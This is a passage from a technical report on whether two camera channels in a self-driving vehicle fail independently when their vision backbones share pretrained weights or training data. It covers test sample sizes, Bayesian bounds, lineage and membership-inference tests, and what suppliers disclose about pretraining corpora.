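Li and colleagues found more widespread correlations among eight language models that they fine-tuned on the same financial news. They attribute this to the models' similar design. But the fine-tuning examples were identical, and the models' makers probably pretrained them on much of the same web text, so the design, the fine-tuning data or the pretraining data could be responsible. The same problem affects the comparisons of language models from different vendors discussed earlier.

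Their test of shared backbones is less relevant to the cameras than it sounds. They froze eight pretrained image networks, added a small trainable layer to each and fine-tuned each on four tasks, from handwritten digits to satellite pictures. A backbone with a low average error rate on one task tended to have low rates on the others. This correlation does not give a joint miss rate, because two channels can have the same average error rate without ever missing the same pedestrian.

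Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues, which measured how often systems that share components fail the same people. They summarize it as supporting the idea that sharing makes such failures more common. But their summary covers both systems built on one foundation model and systems with different models trained on the same data, so it doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared training data.

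An experiment to separate the effects of shared weights and shared data would need at least three kinds of pairs. Researchers could fine-tune two channels from one encoder, two from different encoders trained on the same corpus, and two from encoders trained on corpora with no pictures in common. They would fine-tune each channel on its own road footage, use encoders of similar accuracy, and count the pedestrians that both channels in each pair miss. If pairs with a common corpus missed more pedestrians together than pairs with separate corpora, the difference would measure the effect of the corpus. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, so the evidence that channels inherit joint failures is much stronger for shared weights than for shared data.

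Overlap is easy to find where suppliers disclose their data. Pulfer and colleagues list 18 popular vision backbones that differ in training method and size. They report that all were pretrained on ImageNet except the DINOv2 models, whose larger corpus includes ImageNet. A developer who picked any two of the 18 for diversity would have two encoders trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

### From small networks to current backbones

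The experiments on what fine-tuned image models inherit from pretraining mostly used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, while the largest DINOv2 model that Pulfer and colleagues list has more than 1.1 billion. Wang and Russakovsky leave larger models to future research, so their success in overwriting biases may not hold at that scale.

A larger corpus may have fewer gaps, so a newer backbone may pass on fewer weaknesses. But a large backbone is expensive to retrain, which gives a team a reason to freeze it, and inherited weaknesses survived best in frozen networks. Pulfer and colleagues obtained their results on classification and outlining with a frozen DINOv2 backbone, so vulnerability to attack, at least, is not confined to older networks.

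Some methods fall between freezing and full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues adapted their language models, most of which have 7 or 8 billion weights, by training small additions to the layers and leaving the original weights unchanged. A camera team could do the same with a large encoder. Unlike a new top layer, these additions can change the encoder's features, but the team would have to test whether they remove an inherited weakness as effectively as full fine-tuning does.

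Teams A and B each know how they trained their own channel, so they can record which layers they froze without asking a supplier. If both froze their backbones, and an assessor can't rule out that the two encoders have the same weights, the developer has little basis for expecting fine-tuning on road footage to have made the cameras' failures independent.

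## Whether testing can bound joint failures without the training data

Even if both teams froze their backbones, the developer can test the finished channels on real pedestrians and count how many both channels miss. The lowest joint miss rate it can claim from that count depends mostly on how many pedestrians it can include.

### How many pedestrians a claim needs

If a pair's true joint miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a joint miss is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs so many trials that a pair with rate p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

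(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ about 3/p

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires testing with about 3,000 pedestrians, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 requires about 3 million. The table assumes that each channel alone misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

| Claimed joint miss rate | Highest coincident-failure ratio this allows | Pedestrians needed, with no joint miss | Chance that two independent channels pass |
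|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 99.7% |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 97% |
| below 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 74% |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3 million | 5% |

In the last row, even two channels that really are independent would both miss about three of the 3 million pedestrians, so they would fail the test 19 times in 20. A single joint miss raises the number of pedestrians needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

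These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the mix of test scenes matches the mix on the road. A hundred frames of one pedestrian count as roughly one trial. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a labelling cost of €0.775 to €22.50 per frame. At one frame per pedestrian, labelling 3 million pedestrians would cost between €2.3 million and €68 million, which a large carmaker could afford.

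### The saving that independence promised

A developer who could assume independence could test each channel separately on about 3,700 pedestrians, enough to claim with 95% confidence that both miss rates are below 1 in 1,000, and then multiply the two rates. This would take about 7,400 pedestrians in total, roughly 400 times fewer than 3 million.

The developer still has to justify the multiplication. It could test channel B only on pedestrians whom channel A missed. To show that B misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these, it needs about 3,000 of them. Because A misses only 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting them takes about 3 million pedestrians, so the multiplication no longer saves any testing. A weaker claim needs far fewer pedestrians. If A misses 29 pedestrians and B detects every one, the developer can claim that B misses fewer than 1 in 10 of the people A misses, and collecting 29 misses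 takes only about 29,000 pedestrians.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by way of the correlation ρ between two channels' misses. If each channel has the same low miss rate p, then

joint miss rate ≈ ρ × p + p²

When the miss rates are equal, the correlation ρ equals the error consistency k, which was about 0.19 for the two cameras tested on 100,000 frames. If p is 1 in 1,000, a ρ of only 0.01 raises the joint miss rate from 1 in a million, the rate under independence, to 11 in a million. To keep most of the benefit of independence, ρ has to be about as small as p. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2.7/p² trials, or 2.7 million pedestrians, even if the true correlation is zero. The approximation behind that formula is rough when joint misses are so rare, but the result is close to the 3 million pedestrians needed for the direct test.

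Their own target was much stricter because they wanted evidence about deaths. German traffic in 2019 caused about one death per 250 million kilometres. They required a vehicle at least ten times safer than that, with perception errors causing at most half of the remaining deaths. With one labelled frame every ten metres and 95% confidence, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion frames in the best case. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. Two independent channels would cut the requirement to 52.2 million frames, but with a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, it would be 36.9 billion.

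### Training networks to fail separately

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how correlated the errors of real networks are. They trained pairs of small image networks from scratch on two public collections, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training pictures, designs and methods of setting initial weights.

Only the choice of training pictures changed the correlation much. Pairs trained on the same pictures had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Pairs trained on separate halves of a collection had a correlation of about 0.58 on the letters and about 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Statistical tests rejected independence for every pair.

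The networks trained on separate pictures were also less accurate, which cancelled the benefit of their lower correlation. If the two networks in a pair were about equally accurate, the published averages imply that both got the same letter wrong about 6.5% of the time, whether or not they had shared their training pictures. On CIFAR-10, both networks were wrong on about 26% of the pictures when they had trained on separate pictures, against 22% when they had shared them. A developer who chose the pair with the lower correlation would have had no fewer joint errors on the letters and more on CIFAR-10, so the joint miss rate is a better figure for a safety case than the correlation.

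Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation by adding a training penalty that made each network less likely to give the other's wrong answers. At its strongest, the penalty brought the correlation on the letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%, and the tests still rejected independence. A mild penalty, which left the correlation at around 0.5, raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost 1 percentage point from the original 93.5%.

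Shared difficulty might explain the correlation that remained. To check, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test pictures into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If all the pictures in a group were equally hard and difficulty were the only common cause, the errors within that group would be independent. In the most uncertain group, the mild penalty reduced the correlation to 0.07 on the letters and 0.21 on CIFAR-10. They consider even 0.07 too high to assume independence within the group. A correlation of 0.07 between two cameras that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would mean a coincident-failure ratio of about 71.

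In the group where the networks were most confident, the correlation stayed at 1.0 on the letters and 0.89 on CIFAR-10. This would be the worse problem in a vehicle, because a confident miss gives no warning. Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels, though, since two good networks will both "fail" on a mislabelled letter.

In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25, which supports using different sensors. But Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even the lowest correlations they found would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

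These correlations are not estimates for teams A and B, because none of the networks started from a pretrained backbone and their error rates were far above those of a usable camera channel. The separate halves also came from one collection, so they resemble two suppliers who gather different pictures from the same web more than two suppliers with unrelated sources.

### Failure rates too low to test

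The problem also arises with conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the programs are independent. They would then underestimate the failure rate of a system of three such programs with a majority vote by a factor of about 300.

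Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but can never confirm it at failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Whether the cameras fall in that range depends on how often the vehicle has to brake for a pedestrian. If this happens once every ten hours, a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000,000 comes to one miss in 10 million hours, which is at the edge of the range. The claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 comes to one miss in 100,000 hours, which is well outside it.

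Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an engineer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failure can give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. They add that directly measuring the dependence between two programs runs into the same testing problem.

Experience from earlier projects doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last ten camera pairs all had a low joint miss rate could be 92% confident about the next pair. Even that assumes the new pair resembles the old ones, which is hard to argue if its backbones come from new suppliers.

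According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at its highest safety level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What prior confidence can add

A developer usually has some opinion about a system's failure rate before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that opinion with the test results. The usual method needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can really justify one, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, and the method finds the least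 favourable prior distribution consistent with them.

Suppose that before the test the assessor has confidence θ that the joint miss rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The developer wants to claim a looser limit p. In the worst case, all the favourable belief sits exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. After n pedestrians without a joint miss, the confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

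θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the claim is a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and the goal is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the pair meets the goal needs to test it on about 8,300 pedestrians without a joint miss to reach 95% confidence in the claim. One who starts at 50% needs about 32,700, slightly more than the ordinary test requires without any prior belief. If the assessor assumes only that the rate cannot be below 1 in a billion, one joint miss raises the first requirement from 8,300 pedestrians to about 123,000.

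*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving vehicles to a feasible level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from verification of simple safety subsystems, simulation and the record of similar systems. For two camera channels, a goal of 1 in 100,000 means a coincident-failure ratio of at most 10, and an assessor who doesn't know whether the backbones share weights or training images has little reason to be 90% sure of that. Proof that the backbones have separate histories could raise the starting confidence. In this example, going from 50% to 90% reduces the number of pedestrians needed in the test by about 24,000, which suggests what disclosure might be worth to the developer.

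The Bayesian calculation above also assumes independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative limits for correlated test results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include a separate probability that one failure directly follows another. Such methods suit footage in which a pedestrian missed in one frame is often missed in the next several. But they address correlation between successive trials, so testers must still estimate the correlation between the two channels by counting joint misses.

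### Pictures the backbones have already seen

A test can also underestimate failures if some of its pictures were in a pretraining corpus. An encoder may represent a familiar picture unusually well, so the channel recognises a pedestrian it would have missed in a new scene. If the corpus is undisclosed, the developer can't check whether it contains the test pictures.

Rare scenes carry the greatest risk, because they are hard to film and developers are tempted to take them from the web. Suppose a test contains 30,000 pedestrians, of whom 300 come from public pictures of people lying on roads, crawling or half hidden by smoke. In new pictures of this kind, both channels would miss 12 of every 300 pedestrians, and they never both miss anyone else. The true joint miss rate for this mix is 12 in 30,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the encoders were trained on the public pictures used in the test, the developer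 may count no joint misses and claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

Joint misses are especially easy to undercount when test pictures appear in the pretraining data, because a joint miss is lost from the count if either backbone has seen the picture. Suppose each corpus contains 30% of the test pictures, chosen independently, and a channel never misses a pedestrian in a picture its backbone has seen. Each channel's misses fall by 30%, but joint misses fall by 51%, since only 0.7 × 0.7 of them remain. The coincident-failure ratio doesn't change, so it doesn't reveal the undercount. The size of the effect in practice depends on how much an encoder gains from having seen a picture without its pedestrian labels, which probably varies with the pretraining method.

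Fresh private footage solves this problem without any disclosure. The provenance record already contains the date each team downloaded its backbone, and no supplier can have trained that backbone on scenes the developer filmed afterwards. The developer also has to keep the footage out of both teams' fine-tuning data and have people check the labels. Thirty thousand pedestrians in this footage without a joint miss would support the claim of a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the roads, seasons and hours in the sample. The footage stops being fresh once someone uses its misses to improve a channel.

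### Gaps the testers don't know about

Testers also can't target situations that both corpora lack, but a random sample covers these gaps in proportion to how often they occur, whatever their cause. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100,000 is lying on the road and both channels miss every one of them. A random sample of 30,000 pedestrians has a 74% chance of including no such person, so the developer probably won't discover the gap. But the gap adds only 1 in 100,000 to the joint miss rate, so a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 can still be true. Both channels would still miss anyone lying on the road, however, and an assessor may well want separate evidence for such a foreseeable case.

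Stricter claims need targeted tests, which are harder to choose when the corpora are secret. The developer could have actors lie on a closed road in different clothes, positions and weather. If it stages 300 sufficiently different scenes without a joint miss, it can claim with 95% confidence that both channels miss the person in fewer than 1 in 100 such scenes. If 1 in 100,000 pedestrians is lying on the road, these misses add at most 1 in 10 million to the overall joint miss rate. Meeting 300 such people by chance would take about 30 million pedestrians. The result covers only the kind of scene that was staged, and without disclosure the developer has to guess which other kinds to stage. If the suppliers disclosed what their corpora contain, it could look for shared gaps and stage those first.

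Simulation can produce rare scenes cheaply and safely, but the reliability of the results depends on how realistic the simulation is. Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart both in a virtual world and in a laboratory, where it ran on rollers in front of a printed picture of a car. The vision network often labelled the whole panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the car. The low detection rate appeared only in the laboratory, although a picture on a panel is not a realistic substitute for a car either.

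Two channels could detect every simulated pedestrian in the rain and still both miss real ones. If a generative model trained on web images draws the scenes, it may leave out the same things that the two backbones never learned to recognize. A simulated joint miss is a good reason to investigate, and simulation can show how the vehicle brakes once a channel has detected someone. The rate of joint misses in simulation can support a claim about the road only if the developer has compared simulated misses with real ones.

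### Counting after release

A fleet in service will pass far more pedestrians than any test programme can. The vehicles could start on a few quiet roads under supervision and expand as the evidence grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a statistical method by Bishop and colleagues for such staged deployment. The method uses each failure-free period to support a claim about a limited future period.

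Joint misses are hard to count on the road, because when neither channel detects a pedestrian, neither records one. Counting them requires another source, such as a lidar that logs obstacles or a safety driver who brakes. Without one, testers find only the misses that end in a collision and overlook those where the pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb.

The log also has to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a classifier was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the cameras, each entry should show what both channels detected and what was actually there, since the vehicle's final decision alone doesn't show whether one camera made up for the other's error.

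Retraining also makes joint failures harder to bound. Salako and Muhammad mention methods that carry evidence over from an old version of a vehicle to a new one, some of which rely on the assumption that the change was an improvement. But if retraining makes one camera's model miss more of the pedestrians that the other already missed, the joint miss rate rises. The developer can check for this by replaying recorded footage through the new pair, but claiming a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for that pair would still require about 30,000 pedestrians that neither version had learned from.

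## Whether shared ancestry can be detected without the supplier's help

An assessor who knew that the two backbones had separate histories could start testing with more confidence in the pair. If the suppliers won't disclose those histories, the assessor can still check whether the models share weights and whether their training corpora shared data. Researchers have good tests for shared weights but poor ones for shared data.

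Published descriptions are not much help in detecting shared ancestry. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts nearly 3 million model repositories. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing model ancestry, cites a finding that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent.

### Comparing the weights

Teams A and B downloaded their backbones, so they can give the assessor both files. If the files contain the same numbers, the backbones are the same model. But if one supplier trained the other's model further, every number may have changed slightly, so the assessor needs a statistical test.

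Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built such a test around the order of a network's hidden units, each of which computes one number from its layer's input. The order is arbitrary, because someone could shuffle the units in a layer, reconnect them to match, and get a network with exactly the same outputs. Two networks that start from separate random weights therefore have no reason to hold similar units at the same positions. A fine-tuned copy does, because further training changes a unit's weights but leaves the unit where it was. The test works as follows:

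1. Take the same layer from both networks and compute how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the greatest total similarity.
3. Compute the correlation between the positions of the paired units. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the correlation is 1.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the networks had separate random starts.
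5. Repeat this for the other layers and combine the p-values.

Randomly matching the units of two ten-unit layers would pair every unit with the one in the same position once in 3,628,800 tries on average. The probability is far lower for large models, whose layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 language models of the same design. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of these models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Comparisons of Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. The assessor can also choose the rate of false alarms. If only a p-value below one in a million counts as a link, the test wrongly links about one unrelated pair in a million.

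A supplier could defeat this test by shuffling the units, and the test also requires two networks of the same design. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version. It pairs the units between the two networks twice, using a different signal inside each layer each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated networks looked like ordinary p-values. It also works on models that a developer has pruned, or shrunk by removing layers or units. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B probably went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

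Researchers detected parts of Mistral 7B inside another model, StripedHyena. *modelDNA* describes a way to estimate how much each model contributed when a developer merges several by blending their weights.

Distillation is different because a student network that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher's outputs would not be expected to copy the order of the teacher's units. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent, along with two models that share only their training data. When they trained two language models of the same design on the same text from different random starts, the p-values were scattered as they would be for unrelated models. Two camera encoders could therefore pass this test even if their suppliers had used the same pictures.

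### Weight tests on image encoders

Image encoders also have hidden units, so the test should carry over to them, but Zhu and colleagues tried it only on language models. The closest evidence for images comes from *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), in which Falk, Meynent and colleagues pretrained ten vision transformers on ImageNet and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The average distance between a fine-tuned network's weights and its parent's was 325, while the average distance between two pretrained networks was 2,753. Distance is therefore a good sign of inherited weights, but it doesn't reveal shared data, since all ten pretrained networks had learned from the same ImageNet pictures.

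Falk and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the family tree with an existing method. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false links, was 0.82 when the descendants differed only in how long they had trained. It fell to 0.09 when they also differed in random seed, and to 0 when they differed in training algorithm. This failure matters less for the cameras, because the assessor only needs to know whether the backbones are related, not which came first.

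Comparing encoders' outputs is less reliable than comparing their weights. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how similarly two encoders represent the same inputs. It separated encoders by kind, design or family with an AUC of 0.92. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen related pair above an unrelated one, so 0.5 is guessing. But on eight models derived from known parents, the fingerprint identified the right parent for only four, with an AUC of 0.678. It easily traced copies with rounded weights but matched the descendants of one small network to a different design.

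### Comparing only the answers

A supplier may provide a model only as an encrypted file or an online service. The assessor can then send inputs and see outputs but can't read the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester gives a model and its suspected parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and counts how often both continue with the same token. The tester then repeats the comparison with several control models, known not to be the parent, in place of the suspected parent. If the suspected parent matches significantly more often than every control, the test indicates a link.

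Suppose a model matches its suspected parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 38%. The difference is about 5.5 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. Extensive fine-tuning can prevent it from detecting a parent. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of controls. When they used only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

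Some false links arise because two models learned from similar data. Such a link is an error in a licence dispute, the use Nikolić and colleagues had in mind, but an assessor of redundant channels would want to know about it.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for distinctive mistakes instead. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives wrong answers that unrelated models seldom give. A suspect that repeats those answers is probably a relative. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs, which included fine-tuned, merged and distilled models. In the same comparison, Nikolić's test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain prompts. When the source received plain prompts and many of the suspects received chat-style ones, its AUC was 0.461, no better than guessing. An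 assessor who compares two models through different interfaces could therefore miss a link that is otherwise easy to detect.

Comparing outputs can in principle reveal distillation, which leaves no trace in the order of the units. *TokenPrint* (2026) presents an output fingerprint that also works on models that share no weights. The fingerprint is meant to suggest possible links, which must then be checked with a more specific test.

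An output test on the finished camera channels would add less. It would look for unusual mistakes that both channels make, and the developer already counts shared mistakes when measuring the joint miss rate. Evidence of shared ancestry would mainly be a warning that the channels could fail together in scenes nobody has tested.

### The same wrong answer 99.87% of the time

The pair that Kim and colleagues found, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, shows how much an assessor can learn from answers alone. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the leaderboard's 14,042 questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Random guessing would have produced about 2,000 differences, and an average pair on the leaderboard would have produced about 1,200.

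Kim and colleagues also report that two Llama models with a known connection, one of which adds vision to a closely related language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The pair with no publicly stated link agreed even more closely, and coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

But the figure doesn't show what the link is, and it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The two names may refer to the same weights, one company may have lightly fine-tuned the other's model under a private licence, or one model may have been trained to imitate the other's answers. Someone may also have recorded one model's answers under both names. Shared web text is an unlikely explanation by itself, since many other pairs on the leaderboard probably share it too and agree far less.

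An assessor who saw such a figure for two redundant channels could reject a claim of independence without working out what caused it. Every explanation above except the recording error makes the two models dependent, and the developer would have to show that the recording error was the cause.

### Was this picture in the corpus?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular item. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the usual approach relies on models being more confident, or making smaller errors, on examples from their training data. The difference is large when a small model has gone over its training set many times. Large models see an enormous number of examples only a few times each, so the difference for any one picture is small.

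Some published tests nevertheless report high success rates on models that combine vision and language. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, suspected the comparison pictures were responsible. In one widely used benchmark, the pictures the models had trained on were ordinary photographs, while the unseen ones were newer photographs or AI-generated images. The best reported AUC on this benchmark was 0.82. Miyamoto and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the pictures alone, without using the models under test. It separated the old photographs from the new ones with an AUC of 0.949. A test could therefore score well by detecting which photographs were newer, even if the model had memorised none of its training pictures.

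To remove this shortcut, Miyamoto and colleagues built a model entirely from public data, so they knew what it was trained on. Its vision encoder was trained on about 2.3 billion captioned pictures. They compared 1,000 of those pictures with 1,000 others that were not in the training data but were collected from the web at around the same time, and prepared similar sets for the two later training stages. Existing membership tests did about as well as guessing.

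Two other studies report more positive results. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a test that compares a model's response to a picture with its response to a damaged copy. The test worked slightly better on the output of the frozen encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The pictures may have been in CLIP's own undisclosed corpus, so the paper recommends new benchmarks. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy on some versions of CLIP using only text queries about personal information, though the signal was weaker on a vision transformer. Its success with personal details may not extend to an anonymous street scene.

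Good comparison pictures would be hard to find for the two cameras. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether both backbones trained on a public collection of street photographs. No supplier can have seen the developer's own fresh footage, but it comes from a different camera, at bumper height, with different compression. An encoder may respond to it differently for those reasons alone, so it is a poor control for membership inference, though ideal for measuring the joint miss rate. Pictures from the same websites and years would be better, but because the corpus is secret, the assessor can't be sure the supplier didn't use them too. One solution is to find a photographer who published a random half of a set of pictures and kept the rest private.

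### Was this collection in the corpus?

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many items to establish whether a model trained on a whole collection. Suppose pictures from the collection score higher on a membership test than other pictures, but only by 0.05 standard deviations on average. The test is almost useless for a single picture, because a picture from the collection would outscore a comparison picture only 51.4% of the time. With 10,000 pictures from the collection and 10,000 comparison pictures, the averages would differ by about 3.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 5,000 tests.

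Adding pictures makes the result look more convincing even when the comparison set is badly matched. If the two sets differ by 0.05 standard deviations because one photographer used a sharper lens, the test gives the same result as if training had caused the difference. The sets in Miyamoto's benchmark were carefully matched, yet a classifier could still tell the encoder's training pictures from the others slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.554. Dataset inference on thousands of pictures needs a closer match than that.

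More reliable tests need the supplier's cooperation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), for instance, gives exact tests for language models, but the supplier has to reveal at least part of the order of the training examples.

### What a negative result leaves open

How much a result should change the assessor's mind depends on the test's error rates. Suppose the assessor initially thinks a link is 10% likely. The table compares a test as accurate as Stemma with a membership test that detects 6% of real links and wrongly reports a link in 5% of cases without one.

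| Test | Chance of a link after a positive result | Chance of a link after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Output test with Stemma's error rates | 91% | 1.4% |
| Membership test barely better than guessing | 12% | 9.9% |

A negative result from a good lineage test is therefore useful, provided the test is as accurate on image encoders as on language models. But even backbones with separate lineages could share some training data, a filtering model or a gap in what the web contains. The assessor learns little from the membership test.

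Even a perfect test for shared pictures would not show that two corpora are unrelated, because suppliers can use the same sources without collecting the same items. Suppose a photo website has 1 million street pictures and each supplier takes 10,000 at random. On average, the two selections share 100 pictures, or 1% of each. But both reflect the same photographers' habits, and if none of those photographers took a picture of someone lying on a wet road, neither supplier's encoder learns from one.

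One confirmed link between channels is enough to contradict an independence claim that rests on separate origins, but some links are more serious than others. Shared weights are a strong reason to expect common weaknesses, whereas a few shared pictures are unsurprising, since any two large web collections probably have some in common. Neither finding provides a joint miss rate, and two channels with the same ancestor may still be much safer than one.

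The designers of these tests also worry about different errors than a safety assessor does. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake its tool can make, but for redundant channels a missed link is worse. If a false alarm leads team B to replace a good backbone, the developer loses some time and money, whereas a missed link may leave the same blind spot in both cameras. The assessor should therefore set a lower threshold for suspecting shared ancestry and accept more false alarms.

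### Running the tests on the two cameras

The assessor should start with the weights of the two downloaded backbones, before either team has fine-tuned them. Zhu's first test applies if the backbones have the same design, and the second version if they don't. Neither test has a record on image encoders, so it would be sensible to try them first on a few public encoders whose ancestry is known.

If the test finds a link, team B can choose another backbone before the developer pays to label 30,000 pedestrians. If it finds none, the assessor can largely set aside the worst case, shared weights, which gave a joint miss rate of 1 in 123 in the earlier example of people on crutches. But the test can't rule out that the two encoders were trained separately on one defective corpus, which still gave 1 in 246. So the developer has no basis for claiming the 1 in 10,000 that separate backbones would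 give.

Membership and dataset inference would probably not be worth the effort unless the assessor has a well-matched set of pictures that the suppliers cannot have used. Lineage tests are easier to justify because they can be quick. Zhang and colleagues needed about five minutes of computing to fingerprint one language model and check another against it. At that speed, an assessor could repeat a lineage test each time either team adopts a new version of its backbone.

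## What suppliers disclose about pretraining data today

Assessors can learn little about a model's pretraining corpus by testing the finished model, so they depend mostly on what the supplier publishes. Some suppliers release a model file but keep the corpus secret. Others name the corpus or explain how they built it, but don't release it. A few let anyone download the corpus.

### Nine image backbones

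Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) compared nine image backbones on these points in *Franca*. One is their own model, Franca, which they present as the open alternative to the others, so they had an interest in the result. Anyone can download the weights of all nine, but only Franca and OpenCLIP also have publicly downloadable training data.

The table covers eight of the nine. It leaves out AIMv2, whose training data isn't public either, and adds DINOv3, a newer encoder from Meta.

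| Backbone | Source of the pictures | Can outsiders get them? | Known links to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | Not public | No | Helped to teach AM-RADIO |
| SigLIP 2 (Google DeepMind) | WebLI, 10 billion web images | No | A detector matched phrases to parts of pictures; a larger SigLIP 2 chose examples for the smallest models |
| DINOv2 (Meta) | 142 million images, mostly selected from the web | No | An encoder trained on ImageNet selected the web images; the largest DINOv2 taught the smaller ones |
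| DINOv3 (Meta) | Public Instagram posts and public datasets | Only the public datasets | DINOv2 sorted the Instagram images; the largest DINOv3 taught the smaller ones |
| RADIOv2.5 | Not public | No | CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM, which outlines objects, taught its forerunner AM-RADIO |
| MetaCLIP (Meta) | Common Crawl, a public web archive | Public, but with no ready-made copy | Its builders imitated CLIP's data procedure |
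| Web-SSL | MetaCLIP's data | Public, but with no ready-made copy | Shares MetaCLIP's corpus |
| OpenCLIP | LAION, a public list of captioned web images | Yes | CLIP filtered LAION |
| Franca | ImageNet-21K for the smallest model, LAION images for the others | Yes | CLIP filtered LAION; no larger model taught Franca |

The last column matters as much as the others because several backbones with different names and makers are related. A developer who paired RADIOv2.5 with DINOv2, for example, might be pairing a student with one of its teachers. Even the open corpora depend on undisclosed data. Anyone can inspect the images in LAION, but its builders filtered them with CLIP, whose own training images are not public.

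### How DINOv2 chose DINOv3's pictures

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* outlines how Meta built DINOv2's corpus, which it calls LVD-142M.

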